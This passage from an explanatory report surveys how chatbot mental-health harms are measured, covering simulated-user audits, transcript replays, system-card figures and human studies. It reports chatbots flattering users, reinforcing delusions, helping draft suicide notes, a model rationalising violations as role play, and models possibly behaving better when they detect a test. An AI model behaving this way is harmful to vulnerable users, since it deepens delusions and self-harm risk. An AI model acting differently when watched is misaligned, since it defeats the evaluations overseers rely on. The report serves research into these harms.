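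The team combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement, permission for something risky, or closeness. Each of the 30 resulting simulated users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns, or sooner if the model playing the user judged that the user's goal had been met. An automated judge then scored every turn on 13 kinds of risk.

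Chatbots scored highest for concerning behaviour with users who had psychosis or mania and lowest with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but scores also depended on how users with each condition approached the conversation. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder got worrying replies mainly when they sought closeness or help with a risky plan. Users with depression got them especially when they described their suffering as admirable, and users with mania when they played down their symptoms. These differences affected some chatbots more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores and stayed protective with nearly everyone, while GPT-4o did much worse with psychosis and mania than with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The earlier invented table of steady and manic users showed the same kind of excess, but here the team measured the chatbot's behaviour, and no one could get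 hurt.

Each pairing of a user with a chatbot was tested in only three conversations, so the averages are much more reliable than the score for any single pairing. The journal version, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), adds a study in which clinicians checked the scores. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found trade-offs between the 13 risks, and suspect that a developer who reduces one may increase another.

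Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger test on August 31, 2026. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and had them talk to 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The models came from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. The test produced more than 50,000 conversations and over a million messages. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory.

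The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support more often than the older models.

These percentages don't estimate how often real users get such replies, because all the simulated users were in crisis and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases. The sample size also limits the finding of "almost no cases", since a variant that never facilitated suicide in 650 conversations could still do so in nearly 0.5% of such conversations (the usual 95% upper bound is three divided by the sample size).

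Most of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a task to complete. It would help write a story about suicide when the details suggested that the story was about the user, or draft farewell notes to relatives. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios (*Study*, 2026) that models are poor at detecting distress behind such requests and help with the task instead. The machinist's resignation letter is a milder example of this failure.

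The improvement is relative to very bad earlier systems. In October, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) described research that found chatbots recognise distress well but frequently fail to refer people to resources. A referral rate can therefore rise a good deal and still be too low.

Transluce is independent, but it relied on the companies it was testing. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. It signed legal agreements with both companies and with Google DeepMind, and published a template of those agreements along with the transcripts, the profiles and the judges' results. Readers can therefore check its percentages against the conversations, which they can't do with OpenAI's own figures.

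### Finding the turn that did the damage

A judge who reads only the last reply in a conversation can pass a chatbot that did harm earlier. For example, a user in a manic episode might say at the third turn that lithium dulls her mind, and the chatbot tells her to trust her body. By the sixth turn she is frightened, and the chatbot responds well by giving her a crisis line.

ImpactBench gives its judge all six turns of each conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues drew its 809 measures from 26 sets of tests and used matched teenage and adult users. The models showed helpful behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided harmful ones in 53.1%. Part of this gap may come from scoring whole conversations, since one good reply may be enough to show a helpful behaviour, while avoiding a harmful one requires all six replies to be free of it. A chatbot with a random 10% chance of giving a harmful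 reply at each turn would get through six turns without one 0.9⁶ = 53.1% of the time, which happens to match the benchmark's overall figure. A tester who scored only the final reply would pass that chatbot 90% of the time.

Real slips aren't random, so the tester also needs to know where they occur. The two invented conversations below have each reply scored from 1 (no concern) to 10.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Average |
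|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Battery | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

The two conversations have equal averages, but the battery conversation has the worse last reply and the lithium conversation has the worst reply overall. To fix the lithium conversation, the developer has to correct how the model answers questions about medication, while the battery conversation requires stopping a slow drift.

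*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton audit of ChatGPT, found conversations with nearly identical overall intensity of a behaviour that developed very differently from turn to turn. In SIM-VAIL, the average of the turn scores correlated at 0.87 with the judge's score for the whole conversation, so an average is probably good enough for ranking models. Testers still need the score for each turn to find out what went wrong.

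### Replaying the histories of people who came to harm

In tests with simulated users, a model generates messages like those a disturbed person might write. Clinicians gave mixed ratings to the realism of VERA-MH's simulated users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used real messages from 18 people in the Stanford chat logs who had experienced delusions while using chatbots.

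The team cut the logs into windows of up to 20 messages and removed names and other identifying details. For each message from the user, the model under test receives the transcript exactly as it stood at that point and writes a reply. An automated judge checks the reply for one of 16 behaviours. The test then discards the reply, restores what the original chatbot wrote, and moves on to the user's next message. A model's score for a behaviour is

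score = replies that show the behaviour / all replies tested for it.

The full set has 589 histories and 12,591 messages.

Restoring the original replies makes the test harder in one way and easier in another. If GPT-4o has already called the machinist's battery a breakthrough, the new model has to contradict praise that appears to be its own but that it might never have written. However, the new model's mistakes never build up, because the next message always follows the old reply. This leaves out much of what keeps a spiral going, since the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence in the statistical model of Mehta and colleagues. A replay also can't show whether a better reply at the third turn would have changed the user's fourth message.

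| Source of the replies | Share showing delusional behaviours |
|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

Every model did better than the original transcripts, including GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies. When the team ran it again on the same histories, its rate fell from 86.2% to 50.3% (fourth row). The main reason is that the team had chosen these windows because they showed the harmful behaviours, so even the same model would be likely to show fewer of them on a second run. Some of the drop may be real, since the original chats could draw on memory, hidden instructions and other features that the replay lacks.

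So the fair comparison is with GPT-4o's second run. On that comparison, GPT-5.4's improvement shrinks from 71 percentage points to 35, which is still large. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better than the baseline, did worse than GPT-4o's second run.

A model can also have a low rate of delusional behaviour because it does very little. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, had a rate of 12.8% and would have ranked ahead of GPT-5.4 on that measure alone. However, it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

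The sample is small, with eighteen people who contributed between 3 and 99 windows each. The formula pools all replies, so a person with 99 windows counts about 33 times as much as a person with 3. The main comparisons between models kept their direction when the team left out each participant in turn. The software that replaced names sometimes added professional titles that look odd in a casual chat. These titles may have made the test detectable, and a model that detects a test may behave better than usual.

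In April 2026, Nicholls and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London used a related method. They gave models the history of a single simulated conversation and coded the resulting 200 items by hand, according to Moore, Mock and colleagues. Hand coding avoids the errors of an automated judge, and a shared history makes the models easy to compare. But every result depends on one plot, and a model that responds well to it may respond badly to a story about a romance or a battery.

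### Testing through the app

Most of these tests use the API, which for ChatGPT leaves out OpenAI's hidden instructions, memory, break reminders and banners with crisis hotline numbers. An audit through the app includes them.

The most important part of a product's response sometimes happens outside the chat. For Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, researchers simulated psychiatric crises in real products. With two apps made for schools, Alongside and Sonar, a real person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. A test of the underlying model would have missed these calls. It would also have missed that two other apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the testing without notice to their users.

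Audits of chatbot apps are slow, because someone usually has to type the messages and the app may change before the audit ends. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some through the chat interface and some through the API. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each conversation. The results differed greatly between the interface and the API, and the researchers concluded that API tests alone can't show how chatbots affect people in the real world.

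OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with their APIs. Transluce, by contrast, found that models were not generally safer in the app, apart from the banners.

These findings can both be right. An app may reinforce delusions more than the API does but handle self-harm better, or the reverse, so it could differ a lot from the API without being safer overall. The audits also covered different models. By the time Transluce ran its test, GPT-4o and others of its generation were available only through the API, so its result doesn't cover GPT-4o in the app, where people used it in many of the reported cases.

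The Princeton audit is also small. If its 56 conversations were split evenly, each model had 14 through the app and 14 through the API, and a rate of 50% measured on 14 conversations has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way. When the team retested the same API endpoint two months later, the results were completely reversed, so a gap between app and API may partly reflect the dates of the tests.

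A developer can check more easily than an outsider whether its product gives the same results through the API as in the app. Before release, it can run the same simulated users through the API and a complete copy of the app, including memory, on the same day. An outsider mostly has to wait until the app is public.

### Whether newer models are safer

Transluce's figures suggest that newer chatbots are much safer than older ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found newer chatbots safer, except for Grok. But Moore, Mock and colleagues, whose test appeared the same month as Transluce's, report no consistent improvement with release date.

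Much of the disagreement comes from where each comparison starts. Transluce's oldest models date from May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o. DelusionEval also includes GPT-4 Turbo, which is older and reinforced delusions less. On DelusionEval, OpenAI's models therefore got worse and then better, going from 32% to about 50% and then down to 16%. Transluce's test starts at the peak, so it shows only the improvement from GPT-4o to recent OpenAI models, which DelusionEval also shows.

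The two tests also start models at different points in a conversation. Transluce's users begin a new conversation, so a good model can calm things down before a spiral forms. In DelusionEval, the spiral is often well under way, and the history includes pages of replies in which the chatbot appears to have joined in. A model that is good at preventing spirals could still be poor at getting out of them.

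Averages over several behaviours hide further differences. Among the Claude models in DelusionEval, romantic and other relationship-building behaviour was about twice as common in the large Opus 4.7 (27.0%) as in the small Haiku 4.5 (13.6%). Among the GPT-5.4 models, the mid-sized model had the lowest rate of delusional behaviour. That rate was 2.6 percentage points lower when GPT-5.4 reasoned for longer before answering, but the difference could be due to chance.

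The team found that a large Qwen model repeatedly justified its responses in its recorded reasoning by classing a conversation as creative writing or role play, and so as permitted. In one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be scientifically sentient but could be "alive" within the story through the user's love. Transluce's models failed in a similar way when they helped with stories about suicide. The exclusion for fiction is the hardest part of a criterion to write, and models also seem to have difficulty applying it.

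The evidence supports the claim that recent models from several developers reinforce delusions much less than GPT-4o did. It doesn't justify approving a model just because it is newer than the last one, since Grok 4.20 would have wrongly passed on that basis.

### Whether longer conversations make replies worse

Moore, Mock and colleagues tested how earlier messages affect a system's replies by adding them to fixed windows from the same conversations. When they added 350 messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

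Extra messages might matter only because they give the chatbot more bad replies to imitate, so the team fitted a statistical model that accounts for how often it had already shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised relationship-building behaviour by about 6 points and delusional behaviour by about 4, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Sycophancy and active help with harm showed no clear change, so the effect of extra messages depends partly on which behaviour the tester measures.

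In SIM-VAIL, risk also rose from turn to turn, most steeply with mania and psychosis. This is weaker evidence about the effect of length itself, because the simulated user keeps pressing. Its eighth message may be more extreme than its second, so a chatbot unaffected by length could still give worse replies later in the conversation. Conversations also stopped once the simulated user had obtained a violation, which biases the result in the other direction by removing some of the worst ones from the later turns.

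Models also do worse at ordinary tasks in longer conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a test in which 15 leading models did about 39% worse on average when they received their instructions over several turns instead of all at once. A model that loses track of a writing task may also lose track of a user's mention of stopping medication.

A longer conversation history contains more evidence that something is wrong, and a model that used it well would become more careful. In the study by Jain and colleagues, GPT 5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable when given a user's real conversations. OpenAI now tests models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the danger. It has also built a safeguard, called safety context, that combines warning signs from separate conversations. It reports significant gains for its GPT-6 Astra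 model on all of these tests. Long conversations probably make some behaviours worse in many current models, but developers may be able to reverse the effect.

All of these tests are short compared with the reported cases. The people in the Stanford logs exchanged an average of more than 20,000 messages with their chatbots. Transluce's conversations average about 20, SIM-VAIL stops at ten turns, and even DelusionEval's longest histories cover a small part of the messages most of those people exchanged.

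### What OpenAI now reports

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. Its pre-release mental health tests have come to resemble DelusionEval. In the GPT-5.1 card, from November 2025, OpenAI explains that it typically uses very long conversations in which earlier models have already behaved badly, so the results are close to a worst case. It separately measures how common the problems are in live traffic after launch.

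OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) describes its main tests as hard examples from real use. Like the GPT-5 tests, they were built around cases that existing models handled poorly, which favours any new model. OpenAI partly addresses this by running an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same cases. Astra did as well as Sol or better on every safety test.

OpenAI runs these tests without the safeguards it adds around the model, because it wants the model to be safe without them. In the tests for users under 18, it leaves the teenage protections on, so those scores reflect something closer to the released product than the adult scores do. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. It also improved on emotional reliance and self-harm.

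Scores did not improve steadily across the versions that preceded Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI published these scores for four earlier versions on its hard cases. Each score is the share of replies that OpenAI's policies allow.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 84.6% | 84.4% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Sexual content | 88.8% | 83.6% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
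| Extremism | 94.3% | 92.5% | 94.3% | 90.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the June update in all three categories. Some of these drops may mean little. The extremism scores match three, four and five failures in a test of 53 conversations. If the test was that small, the fall from 94.3% to 90.6% reflects only two more failed conversations. A developer that wants to detect a regression of a few points needs several hundred cases in each category, and should publish how many it used.

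Comparing one system card with another is even riskier, because OpenAI's policies, judges and test sets change over time. Set-up mistakes can also affect results. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's results on its general health test because the original run had been misconfigured.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update dated October 7, has separate sections on MentalHealthBench and on mental health tests with adversarial simulated users. The company now uses fixed conversations, replays and simulations together, which makes sense because each can catch failures the others miss.

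The day after that update, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had tested OpenAI's product for teenagers and found failures in five key areas. This is consistent with Astra's gains because the system card compares Astra with the previous model, while Common Sense Media was deciding whether the product was safe enough for a child to use.

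## Finding out whether flagged conversations injure people

Two raters can agree perfectly about which conversations meet a criterion even if those conversations hurt nobody. Finding out whether they do harm requires learning what happened to real people, because tests with simulated users can't show effects such as the loss of a job or marriage.

By late 2025, few researchers had studied whether flagged conversations injure people. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Diel, Torous and colleagues sorted 119 papers into five categories. Their searches ended in November 2025.

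| Category | Papers | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of harms | 32 | Argument, with no new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests of chatbots on invented cases |
| Cognitive overreliance | 15 | Five correlational studies, four interview studies, three experiments |
| AI dependence | 36 | 19 correlational surveys, one experiment |
| AI psychosis | 7 | Six theoretical papers, one test of chatbots |

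Diel and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how often most of these harms occur and how they affect users. They found the firmest evidence for cognitive overreliance, the loss of mental performance that can follow from handing tasks to a chatbot. They excluded papers about benefits, so the review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. They also included preprints and didn't grade the quality of the studies.

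### Predicting an injury and causing it

An organisation can test a criterion by comparing what happens over time to users who meet it and users who don't. It has to measure those outcomes outside the chat. The emotional reliance criterion drafted earlier includes people who say the chatbot has replaced their friends, so those users will look isolated on any measure taken from the same conversations.

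Even with a good outside measure, the comparison can be misleading. In an invented example, 10% of lonely people and 1% of everyone else lose touch with their last close friend within a year, regardless of what they say to a chatbot.

| | Lonely at the start | Not lonely at the start | Lost their last close friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 flagged users | 6,000 | 4,000 | 640 (6.4%) |
| 10,000 unflagged users | 1,000 | 9,000 | 190 (1.9%) |

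Flagged users are more than three times as likely to lose the friend, although the chatbot did not contribute to the loss. The criterion is still useful for finding people who might welcome help, but making the chatbot less warm would not save any of the 640 friendships.

Comparing lonely flagged users with lonely unflagged users would reveal the mistake, since 10% of both groups lose the friend. The comparison only works if someone measured loneliness at the start, along with anything else that makes people more likely both to use the chatbot and to come to harm, such as a divorce or a manic episode.

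Researchers can also mistake a harmful behavior for a harmless one. If a chatbot flatters nearly everyone, flattery will hardly predict who gets hurt, even if it does a lot of damage.

### Joining surveys to usage logs

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, compared flags on conversations with what users said about themselves. The researchers used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs such as affection or requests for emotional support. They also received 4,076 responses to a pop-up survey, and could compare survey answers with classifier results for about 400 people.

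Survey respondents who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had a larger share of conversations flagged for affection, for seeking support and for treating the chatbot as human. So the flags match something users recognise in themselves. Calling ChatGPT a friend isn't an injury, though, and the survey didn't collect diagnoses or record whether anyone had lost sleep or work. It also covered only people who used the website and chose to answer.

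Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of voice mode rarely triggered a given classifier. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and for a few users it flagged more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide those few. When Phang and colleagues followed people over time, the rate stayed flat or fell for most and rose for a small group. They couldn't tell whether the chatbot or some event in the person's life caused the rise.

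Their data also show how much self-selection matters. In ordinary use, most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text, which makes voice look riskier. But when an experiment in the same project assigned people to voice or text at random, text chats contained more emotional content. The experiment gave many participants a topic, so it doesn't reproduce ordinary use, but the most likely reason for the reversal is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

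### A month of assigned chatbot use

Random assignment deals with self-selection because it spreads lonely people about evenly across the groups. Fang and colleagues (2025) report that experiment in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The researchers gave each participant a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to nine groups of about 109, each combining one mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one type of conversation (personal topics, practical topics or no set topic). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

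The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned.

The second result doesn't show that heavy use is harmful, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk. Only the mode and the topic were assigned at random. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also finished the month lonelier. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's scores at the start, but that can't account for later events.

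The null result also has limits. With about 327 people per mode, the trial would probably have detected a difference of at least a fifth of a standard deviation but could have missed a smaller one. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any effect that appeared within days and then levelled off. Only 981 of the 2,539 people they recruited finished. If people who became upset were more likely to quit, the results understate any harm.

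The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised less, and Fang and colleagues say that the time of year could explain such changes. So the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

Phang and colleagues summarise the same trial more favourably to voice, reporting less loneliness, dependence and problematic use among voice users than among text users who spent the same amount of time. But people given a voice chatbot chose to talk for longer, so matching on time compares ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users, who may have been lonelier to begin with. Adjusting for something that happens after assignment can bring back the bias that random assignment removed, so the plain finding of no significant effect is safer to use.

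Participants also used ChatGPT very little. They exchanged a little over 300 messages each on average, while the people in the Stanford chat logs exchanged more than 20,000. They were paid volunteers who talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day, so their use was very different from the machinist's in his fifth week.

### Trials of chatbots built for companionship

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) includes a comparison group, which the ChatGPT trial lacked. For three weeks, 183 people either talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, or played word games, and researchers checked daily that they did the task. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported a greater effect on their social lives, but that view was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused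 the difference.

With 183 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also started using Replika because the researchers asked them to, so the results provide little evidence about people who seek it out because they have nobody else.

A second approach varies how strongly the chatbot seeks a relationship with the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long study that did this with steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal activity. Each week, the researchers measured separation distress by asking participants how sad they felt when the conversation ended.

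This distress rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and by a further 0.6 points a week for each unit of added relationship-seeking. Attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot, so a developer who tested only the least and most relationship-seeking versions would have missed the one that people grew most attached to.

Over the same month, people enjoyed the conversations less. This pattern alone doesn't show harm. It may resemble addiction, in which people keep wanting something after they stop enjoying it, but the paper points out that novelty also wears off in healthy human relationships while attachment deepens.

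More serious distress can occur when an AI companion disappears. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of the companion app Soulmate after it shut down. Users compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. We can't tell from such interviews how many users felt this severe distress, because those who weren't upset are unlikely to agree to an interview.

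### Agreement and the willingness to apologise

The best experimental evidence on sycophancy concerns disputes between people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute in which online commenters had judged one person to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either supported that person or agreed with the commenters, and answered questions from that person's point of view. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

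| Difference with the sycophantic chatbot, on a seven-point scale | Invented dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The effect on repair persisted when people discussed their own lives, but it was about a third as large, which is a reason not to rely on studies of invented disputes alone. Cheng and colleagues also checked that their sycophantic chatbot supported users about as often as commercial models did, so the result doesn't depend on an unrealistically flattering chatbot.

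The version published in Science in 2026 has three experiments and 2,405 participants, according to The Decoder. Neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a difference. Participants still preferred the sycophantic replies. In the earlier version, participants rated these replies 9% higher for quality, so a company that measured user satisfaction would have recorded an improvement.

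These outcomes are what people said, minutes after the conversation, that they would do. Some who didn't plan to apologise would have done so once they calmed down, and others who said they would apologise would never have done it. Messaging people a week later to ask whether they had spoken to the other person would have measured injury much better.

Neither of the two original experiments had a group that received no advice, so we can't tell whether the sycophantic chatbot hardened people's views or the other chatbot softened them. A developer can still use the results to choose between the two designs, but they don't establish that a sycophantic chatbot leaves people worse off than if they had asked nobody.

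Cheng and colleagues found that personality, demographics and attitudes to AI barely changed the effect of sycophancy, and they suggest that anyone can be susceptible. That is reasonable for ordinary quarrels, but the team chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing participants, so the experiments can't show what sycophancy does to a person in a manic episode.

### Which came first

When researchers can't assign chatbots at random, they can still establish the order of events. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents who were surveyed twice. Anxiety and depression in the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots in the second, but early dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. This suggests that unhappiness leads teenagers to chatbots rather than the reverse.

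However, if a chatbot worsens someone's mood within days and the mood then recovers, two surveys months apart will miss the change. A meta-analysis of 21 papers found that loneliness and chatbot use were linked in both directions. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the studies measured different things.

Medical records contain clinicians' diagnoses, but they rarely show who used a chatbot. The Vanderbilt search found 28 cases among 215,712 patients, but it doesn't show how many of those patients used chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health, based on surveys of the general public and of chatbot users, and notes that there are few figures for psychiatric patients. If the share among the Vanderbilt patients was in that range, the 28 cases would be between 1 in 1,900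 and 1 in 3,900 users.

That still isn't the risk from using a chatbot, because the search missed unrecorded cases and some of the 28 patients would have deteriorated anyway. To estimate the added risk, a hospital would have to ask every patient on admission whether they use chatbots, then compare those who do with similar patients who don't.

Case reports can establish that a harm occurs, and they sometimes include a sequence of events that points to its cause. In drug safety, doctors look for symptoms that fade when the patient stops taking a drug and return when the patient takes it again. This is hard to observe with chatbots, because patients usually stop using the chatbot and start antipsychotic medication in the same week, when they are admitted to hospital.

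Experts disagree about how much these cases prove. Kumari (2026), in an editorial in a British psychiatry journal, writes that chatbot psychosis "is no longer just a hypothesis". Diel and colleagues call the research largely speculative. Much of this disagreement goes away if the question is more specific. The case reports and records make it hard to deny that some people's delusions grow while a chatbot confirms them. Nobody yet knows how many of those people would have stayed well without the chatbot. Chung (2026), who reviewed harms reported in the media, says that only formal safety monitoring can show whether the reports match a real clinical pattern.

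Morrin proposes that clinicians file brief reports of suspected cases, ask patients to donate their transcripts and, with consent, link these to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Raters could then test a criterion directly by applying it to the transcripts without knowing what happened to the patients. Morrin also suggests short experiments that measure how certain a person feels after a conversation, whether they would still consider evidence against their view, how strongly they want to continue, and how they sleep that night. These outcomes are common enough to study in a few hundred people, but researchers would still have to show that they lead to injuries.

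### How many people a study needs

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users of a neutral chatbot develops a serious delusion within a year, and that a sycophantic chatbot doubles the risk to 2 in 10,000. The usual formula for the number of people in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. (The formula is slightly simplified for rare outcomes.) This gives 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or about 235,000 people in each group for a year. If the trial lasts only four weeks, there is a thirteenth of the time for cases to occur, and each group needs about 3 million people.

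A trial the size of the ChatGPT experiment would almost never include a case. Even if all 981 participants had used the sycophantic chatbot for the four weeks, the expected number of cases would be 0.015, or one case in about 66 such trials. So the absence of delusions in a published trial is no evidence that a chatbot doesn't cause them.

Studying people at higher risk would reduce the number of participants needed. If the yearly risks in the two groups were 1% and 2%, as they might be among people with an earlier psychotic episode, about 2,300 people in each group would be enough. But an ethics committee would be least willing to expose these people to a flattering chatbot. Researchers could avoid that problem by giving half the participants a more protective chatbot than the one they already use, and counting relapses in both groups.

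A large developer has enough users to do this with the general public. It could release a safety update to a random half of its users a few months before the rest. Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about and agree to experiments on their emotional well-being, which seems right. But those who agree may be healthier and less absorbed in the chatbot than those who don't. The developer would also need data on hospital admissions, which it normally can't access. If one user in a thousand agreed to link their medical records, a service with 800 million users would have 800,000 people to study, which is enough for the first calculation.

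### Loss of skill among doctors

Skill is easier to study than delusion because almost everyone has some and a test can measure it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot bowel growths during colonoscopy. It compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres adopted it with those they did without AI in the three months after.

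The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points. The margin of uncertainty is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true drop could be small or very large. A 6-point drop would mean that doctors working without AI find adenomas in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients.

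This outcome is much closer to an injury than a questionnaire score is, and any harm falls on the patients rather than the doctors who used the system. But the study has no comparison group of doctors who never worked with AI, so a busier schedule or a change in the patients could account for some of the fall. The system also marked suspicious areas on a screen rather than talking with the doctors. The result is therefore strongest as evidence about weakened checking and lost skill, and we can learn little from it about conversation.

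Diel and colleagues found experiments in which people did worse on later tasks after handing earlier ones to a chatbot. Results on critical thinking were inconsistent. In one study, people got worse at the task but better at checking the AI's work, which may suit an accountant but not a student. The experiments didn't adequately compare chatbots with calculators or search engines, so nobody knows whether chatbots erode skill more than older tools did.

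### Evidence that chatbots help

Some trials show benefits. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a preregistered trial in which US and UK adults either had one session with a chatbot designed to help them rethink their beliefs about a breakup or only answered questionnaires. The researchers aimed to recruit 220 people, and their main outcome was distress seven days later. People who had the session were less distressed.

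The one-week follow-up is much longer than the few minutes in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. But because the comparison group only filled in forms, some of the benefit could come from setting aside time to think about the breakup, or from expecting to feel better. Writing a letter to an ex-partner might help as much. The chatbot also had one narrow task, and its success doesn't show that a general chatbot would help someone who consults it about the same breakup every night for two months.

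Most research on chatbots built for therapy is at an early stage. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbot Interventions* found 21 studies in 11 countries, mostly of programs based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Evidence of benefit therefore comes mainly from supervised use of special-purpose chatbots, while reports of serious harm come mainly from unsupervised use of general ones. Comparing the two can't show whether either kind of chatbot does more good than harm.

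A trial can also miss both harm and benefit if they affect different people and cancel out in the average. If a chatbot lowers 90 people's scores on a loneliness scale by one point each and raises 10 people's scores by nine points each, the average change is zero. Researchers should report both the average and the number of people who got much worse. They also need a comparison group, because some people get much worse in any month even without a chatbot.

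### Which criteria have outcome evidence

| Criterion | What studies of people have shown | What still rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided agreement in personal disputes | A sycophantic chatbot lowers willingness to make amends, compared with a critical one | Whether people act differently, and for how long |
| Emotional reliance | Relationship-seeking chatbots increase attachment and sadness at parting | The point at which attachment becomes harmful |
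| Lost skill and weakened checking | Performance falls in some tasks after work with AI | Whether the loss lasts, and which skills are worth keeping |
| Confirming a delusion | Some patients' delusions grew during chatbot use | How much the chatbot added |
| Handing over personal decisions | Some users express regret in later messages | Nearly everything else |
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm | Individual cases | How often a reply changes what someone does |

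An organisation can keep the criteria in the last three rows even though the evidence for them is weak. Psychiatrists already avoid confirming patients' delusions, and no ethics committee would approve a randomised trial that encouraged some participants to kill themselves. The organisation can forbid such replies on clinical judgement, because the possible injury is grave and users lose almost nothing of value without them.

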